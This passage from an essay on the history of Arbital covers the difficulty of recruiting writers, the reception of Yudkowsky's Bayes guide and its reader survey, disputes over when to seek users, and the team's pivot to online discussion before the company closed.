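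Yuan also objected to modular writing. If he wrote a few pages of a longer sequence, readers would understand them only if other people's pages were good, and he might have to adopt a framing he thought inferior. If he wrote the entire sequence, he would have to keep all the earlier pages in mind while imagining how a stranger would read the next one. He would have been happier explaining logarithms to Alice, then to Bob, then to Charlie. Authors were also supposed to write several versions of an explanation as lenses, but these were for categories of reader, such as Math 1, rather than for individuals who could tell the author which step was confusing.

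Yuan could not remember how much of this he had told Rogstad at the time. If he had left things out, he thought it was because he was worse then at noticing what dissatisfied him and felt mild social pressure to be enthusiastic. Another commenter thought the team could have tested its assumption with little effort by asking people for explanations before building the software. Yuan's case suggests that only finished explanations would have counted as evidence, since people might promise to think about it just to be polite.

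Wikipedia is an obvious objection to Yuan's account, because its contributors also write for strangers and get little public credit. Some commenters replied that a Wikipedia article is easier to start, since it only has to be informative, and that people will often contribute just to correct a mistake.

A founding member of the Czech Wikimedia chapter, whom another commenter thanked as Jan, gave a fuller answer. He was the seventh registered user of Czech Wikipedia and later served as an administrator and on its arbitration committee. In his experience, dedicated volunteers wrote Wikipedia, and they kept going because they worked with other committed people, received feedback, and gained responsibility and power. Much of his early work was translating community norms and setting up procedures, including ways to settle disputes. He saw an "almost complete lack" of such community design in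 Andreev's account of Arbital.

This criticism was somewhat harsh, since Arbital had reviewers, trusted editors and quality grades. Someone replied by pointing to Bruylant's work with contributors, but largely accepted the criticism. A good reputation among a dozen contributors was also worth much less than one on Wikipedia.

When a commenter suggested that Arbital had no good plan for incentives, someone replied, "I designed a solution from the start, I'm not stupid." This was almost certainly Yudkowsky, since the discussion that followed treated the plan as his. He said that the full design would have given people reasons to write, but that the team ran out of time before building those features. He also said he had never expected the versions the team built to attract many users, and had told them so.

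Commenters asked him to describe the solution, but he did not do so in that discussion, so there is little basis for judging whether it would have worked. One commenter doubted that lack of time was the obstacle, because the team later had time to try a different product. The order of work was also a problem, because the five-part plan put rating and karma last. If Yudkowsky's incentives depended on those features, the team would have reached them only after finding the writers the incentives were supposed to attract.

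## How did readers respond, and what did the team conclude?

Andreev first showed Arbital to people around April 2015, after about three months of coding. The site was sparse and unattractive, so he mostly explained the idea. In the *Arbital postmortem* he called the reception lukewarm. People told him it seemed interesting but perhaps wasn't for them.

Much of Arbital's value was going to come from many features working together, and he thought he had failed to get this across, so he did not conclude that the idea was bad. He may have been right, since people who have only heard a description can't say much about how a tool would suit them. In hindsight he would have spent a month or two drawing detailed pictures of the screens, printing them and showing them to possible users and to Yudkowsky. He never did this, partly because he disliked the work and partly because a usable version always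 seemed to be a month or two away.

MIRI's staff got a working version at the end of 2015, and Andreev was excited that someone other than Yudkowsky would finally use the site. In January 2016, Arbital told readers of its blog to expect more alignment pages from MIRI. But Andreev recalled that others at MIRI took "many many months" to start using the site, and then did so only slowly. This was worse news than the lukewarm demonstrations, because MIRI's staff worked with Yudkowsky, the site's official subject was their own field, and they had real software to try.

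Andreev later thought he should have stopped building at this point and looked for users. For example, he could have tried to move the Agent Foundations Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI alignment, onto Arbital. The plan put explanations before discussion, but the forum's members were easy to reach and already had something to write about.

### The survey after the Bayes guide

Readers were much more enthusiastic about the Bayes guide, which Yudkowsky used for Arbital's first public announcement. Those who reached the end could answer a short survey, and Arbital published the results in *Some men just want to watch the world learn*.

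| Question | Published answers |
|---|---|
| Do you want to learn other topics in a similar way? | Yes 77% |
| Would you link the guide to a friend who wanted to learn Bayes' rule? | Definitely 45%, probably 45% |
| Did you understand Arbital's core features by the end? | Yes 62%, no 15% |
| How was your experience with Arbital overall? | Great 42%, good 42% |

The post is undated but was probably written between February and April 2016. In January the team planned to launch publicly by the end of March. By the time of the survey it expected to launch towards the end of April, a delay it had announced in an earlier post.

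Arbital did not say how many people answered. All the published figures could have come from only 11 to 13 answers to each question, or from many more. For example, the 77 per cent in the table could be 10 people out of 13 or 770 out of 1,000.

The survey also missed readers who gave up before the end, who were the most likely to have disliked the guide. Many of those who finished had presumably come because they already liked Yudkowsky's writing. Both factors probably made the results more favorable than a survey of everyone who opened the guide would have been.

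The survey also didn't test what people had learned. One reader wrote that they had never been good at Bayes' rule, even after a course that covered it, and now felt they understood it. That is encouraging, but people can feel they understand a rule without being able to use it.

The answers are better evidence about the guide than about the site. People's answers about Arbital were so similar to their answers about the guide that the team suspected most had treated the Arbital question as another question about the guide. Only 62 per cent said they understood the core features, although they had just used some of them, and the team saw a lot of room for improvement.

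The team hoped some of these readers would become writers. In *Finishing your Bayesian path on Arbital*, Yudkowsky, So8res and alexei (2016) thanked people who had completed a path and invited them to help create more mathematics pages. They also offered a couple of "less polished" pages on Bayesian reasoning to anyone who preferred to keep reading.

### A reader who disliked the questionnaire

The most detailed outside criticism of the reading experience came from a post on the blog Drossbucket. The blogger published it there in February 2017 but had copied it from an older Tumblr post. The original probably dates from 2016, since in it the blogger treats the Bayes guide as Arbital's opening example and expects the site to let more people contribute later.

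The blogger's main complaint was the "clunky, prescriptive questionnaire". Readers can usually tell whether they can follow an explanation by looking at it, so the blogger wanted many explanations in one place and no questions beforehand. To the blogger, the guide felt like a Choose Your Own Adventure book in which every adventure was Bayes' theorem again. The blogger knew a fair amount of mathematics but preferred the beginner's version to the more advanced ones because it used concrete examples. A questionnaire that sorts people by ability would probably have sent this reader to the wrong page. Arbital's lenses were closer to what the blogger wanted, but the Bayes guide made them less obvious by starting with questions.

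The blogger also complained that the pages all felt like the same textbook, which lenses alone would not have fixed. The blogger wanted different styles of explanation at each level and used derivatives as an example. The mathematician William Thurston had listed many ways to think about a derivative, and the blogger found that some felt natural and gave a reason to learn the others. People differ in which ones they find natural, so a single scale from easy to hard isn't enough to decide where a reader should start. The blogger expected the pages to become more varied as more people contributed, but wasn't sure that collecting such varied material on one site was worth the trouble.

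The blogger also thought Bayes' theorem was a politically poor choice for the first example, and that almost any other mathematical topic would have been less controversial. Yudkowsky's followers were known for their enthusiasm for the theorem, so newcomers could easily see the guide as advocacy.

### Was anyone allowed in?

Other people never read enough to judge the explanations. When Andreev posted *What's up with Arbital?* in spring 2017, one commenter was sad that the project seemed to be over before he had understood how it was meant to work. He had put off looking into it because smart people seemed enthusiastic and he assumed he could do it later. Another had sent people to the site and felt guilty about straining its servers before it was ready for the public.

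Several commenters believed they needed an invitation. One had asked how to contribute and was told there was a waiting list, and another had tried to create an account and failed. Andreev replied that registration worked and that the site was not invite-only. He said the team had approached many potential math writers, though not through LessWrong. They had considered opening the site more widely several times, and he thought they should have done so at least once.

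The confusion was reasonable, because someone who read the December 2016 announcement quickly could easily have thought that the whole site was closed. In it, Andreev and Eric B described the new discussion platform as a "closed beta" that would accept people a few at a time. Others could still write pages, but Arbital did not promise to show those pages in the main feed.

Visitors who did get in had trouble taking part. By default they could only propose a comment, which the page's owner had to approve. Andreev admitted that the team had worried about trolls "somewhat prematurely". One commenter found an Arbital post through Facebook and wanted to reply, but he saw no box to type in, so he replied on Facebook. Pages could also take up to 30 seconds to load. Andreev thought the biggest problem was probably that the team could not decide what users should do once they arrived.

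### Two hundred readers on a good day

Andreev remembered Arbital having roughly 50 to 200 readers a day in 2016, most of whom came from Yudkowsky's older essay, *Bayes' Theorem*. That essay opens with a notice recommending that people read the "vastly improved" Arbital guide instead. Most of Arbital's readers had therefore been looking for an explanation of Bayes' rule, often Yudkowsky's in particular, so the traffic is weak evidence of whether Arbital could attract readers to other subjects or authors.

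Andreev knew that many people loved the guide, but he could not tell whether they liked Arbital's format or Yudkowsky's writing. He also realized that readers could not appreciate what the software did for them, because they never saw the worse explanation they might otherwise have read.

Some readers noticed the format. A blogger on Freethought Blogs followed the notice from the old essay and, in *Back to Basics* (2018), praised the guide for asking about prior experience and adjusting the explanation to match. The blogger also liked the diagrams and the repeated explanations of one concept, though an ordinary web page could have provided those too. In the comments on the postmortem, a parent who had given up on understanding Bayes' rule wrote that the guide had taught them and their daughter to reason with it.

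The team could have investigated Andreev's question by giving half the readers the tailored routes and the other half one fixed version of Yudkowsky's text. At 50 to 200 readers a day, a month would have brought 1,500 to 6,000 people, probably enough to detect a large difference. The team already tracked how many readers stayed and adjusted the guide over several months to improve that figure, but Andreev mentions no such comparison. Soares's logarithm guide could also have helped separate the effect of the format from that of Yudkowsky's prose, but Andreev reported no reader figures for it.

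### When should users try it?

Throughout 2015, Andreev and Yudkowsky disagreed about how soon to look for users. Andreev wanted to build something small quickly and learn from people's reactions. Yudkowsky believed that users don't know what they want and can't give meaningful feedback until they have used the product. Andreev also wanted users as a check on whether the two of them were building the right thing. Yudkowsky thought he could judge that himself, and said he could bring in users as soon as the product was ready.

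Yudkowsky gave his side in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, in a dialogue with an unnamed "Startup Founder 1". In the postmortem, Andreev identified himself as that founder. Yudkowsky warned that his retelling was unfair to the people involved, so the dialogue is a better guide to his own views than to Andreev's.

The founder in the dialogue wants to show people a primitive version as soon as possible, but Yudkowsky predicts that they will not want it. The two disagree about what makes a minimum viable product, the smallest version that can test whether people want something. Yudkowsky says it must be the best tool in the world for at least one task. He argues that people have no reason to switch to anything worse, so they will reject an early version even if the finished product would have succeeded, and the founder will learn nothing from their refusal. He does see some use in watching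 a friend try an early version, provided the founder predicts beforehand which parts will cause trouble.

This is a good reason not to draw strong conclusions from the April 2015 demonstrations. But the argument works only if somebody says in advance what a finished version must do and roughly when it will exist. Otherwise the developers can blame every disappointing result on the product not being ready.

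It also assumes that the way to test demand is to release a product. The commenter with startup experience disagreed. He thought founders should list the assumptions their plan depends on and test each one with as little time and money as they can, faking parts of the product if necessary. To find out whether people liked Arbital's way of reading, the team could have asked Yudkowsky for one explanation and built a plain website around it, without editing tools, which he thought would take about a week. To find out whether readers wanted more, the team could have published one guide and asked its readers to join a mailing list or donate.

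A week was probably optimistic, given how long the Bayes guide took to write. But the coding estimate was plausible, because an author had typed the guide's four routes by hand. A simple website could have offered the same questions and pages in the same order, so the team could have learned what readers thought before building the system that generated paths.

Another commenter said the team had collected evidence of low demand but had not trusted it. Andreev answered that a working product would have let them try many things, though in practice they tried only a few.

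If Yudkowsky did warn the team that the versions it built would not attract many users, he was right. But those versions would also have attracted few users if hardly anyone had wanted the finished site, so the outcome does not show that his design would have worked. Andreev agreed that the team never got far enough to test Yudkowsky's claim about bringing in users. He thought getting that far would have taken a long time, but accepted that it might have been the better path, given how things ended.

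Meanwhile, working without users wasted some development time. Andreev built a question-and-answer system, but nobody asked any questions. He also built private copies of Arbital that people could run at their own web addresses. He estimated that better priorities could have sped up development by about 25 per cent. Schwartz, the designer who helped before the MIRI launch, had often pressed him to drop features, and Andreev later decided that this advice was right overall, even when the details were wrong.

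### The team takes over

By about August 2016, when the company raised its money, the team could see that things were not going well. Andreev thought the main cause was that they relied completely on Yudkowsky to decide what to build and how. Yudkowsky often overruled them, always with a decent reason, and they could not predict what he would want next. He wasn't in the office every day, so they often had to wait for him.

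Andreev also described Yudkowsky as the only person seriously using the product, and often joked that the team would end up with a website that only one person in the world could use. The description seems too strong for the summer of 2016, when about a dozen people were regularly writing mathematics pages, but it was probably true of the more elaborate features. Some of these solved a problem that only Yudkowsky had, and there were others that even he did not use.

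Andreev, Rogstad and Zolayvar decided to make the product decisions themselves and to ask Yudkowsky for advice only occasionally. Andreev concluded that whoever runs a project should never accept a part of the plan that makes no sense to them, because they can't explain it to others or learn from it if it fails. Because all three were now responsible for the product, they argued over tiny details and worked more slowly. Andreev later concluded that one person should have had the final say.

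The team then spent about a month deciding to give up on mathematics, where they could not find enough writers, and choosing what to do instead. Andreev had repeatedly considered turning Arbital into a blogging site for mathematicians, but the idea had seemed too far from the plan for a wiki. The team chose online discussion, which had been part of the plan from early on. They built the new version around claims, which were pages that each stated one proposition. Readers could estimate the probability that the proposition was true or say how strongly they agreed with it, and authors could reuse the claim in other posts. The team kept most of the existing software, redesigned the front page and concentrated on the local rationalist community. This time they interviewed users and drew screen mock-ups.

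The team publicly presented the move from mathematics to discussion as progress. Andreev and Eric B wrote in December 2016 that the mathematics project had given them a foundation for their bigger goal of fixing online discussion. Arbital announced discussion as its "next pillar" and argued that, with so little programming time, several workable parts were better than one highly polished part. Both arguments were reasonable, but the team left out that it could not build a large enough community around mathematics, as Andreev later said plainly. Arbital also planned to grow slowly by invitation to protect the quality of discussion, although a shortage of users had been its main difficulty for more than a year.

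Rogstad and Zolayvar left in 2017 after disagreeing with Andreev about the company's direction, and he was closing it down by early 2018.
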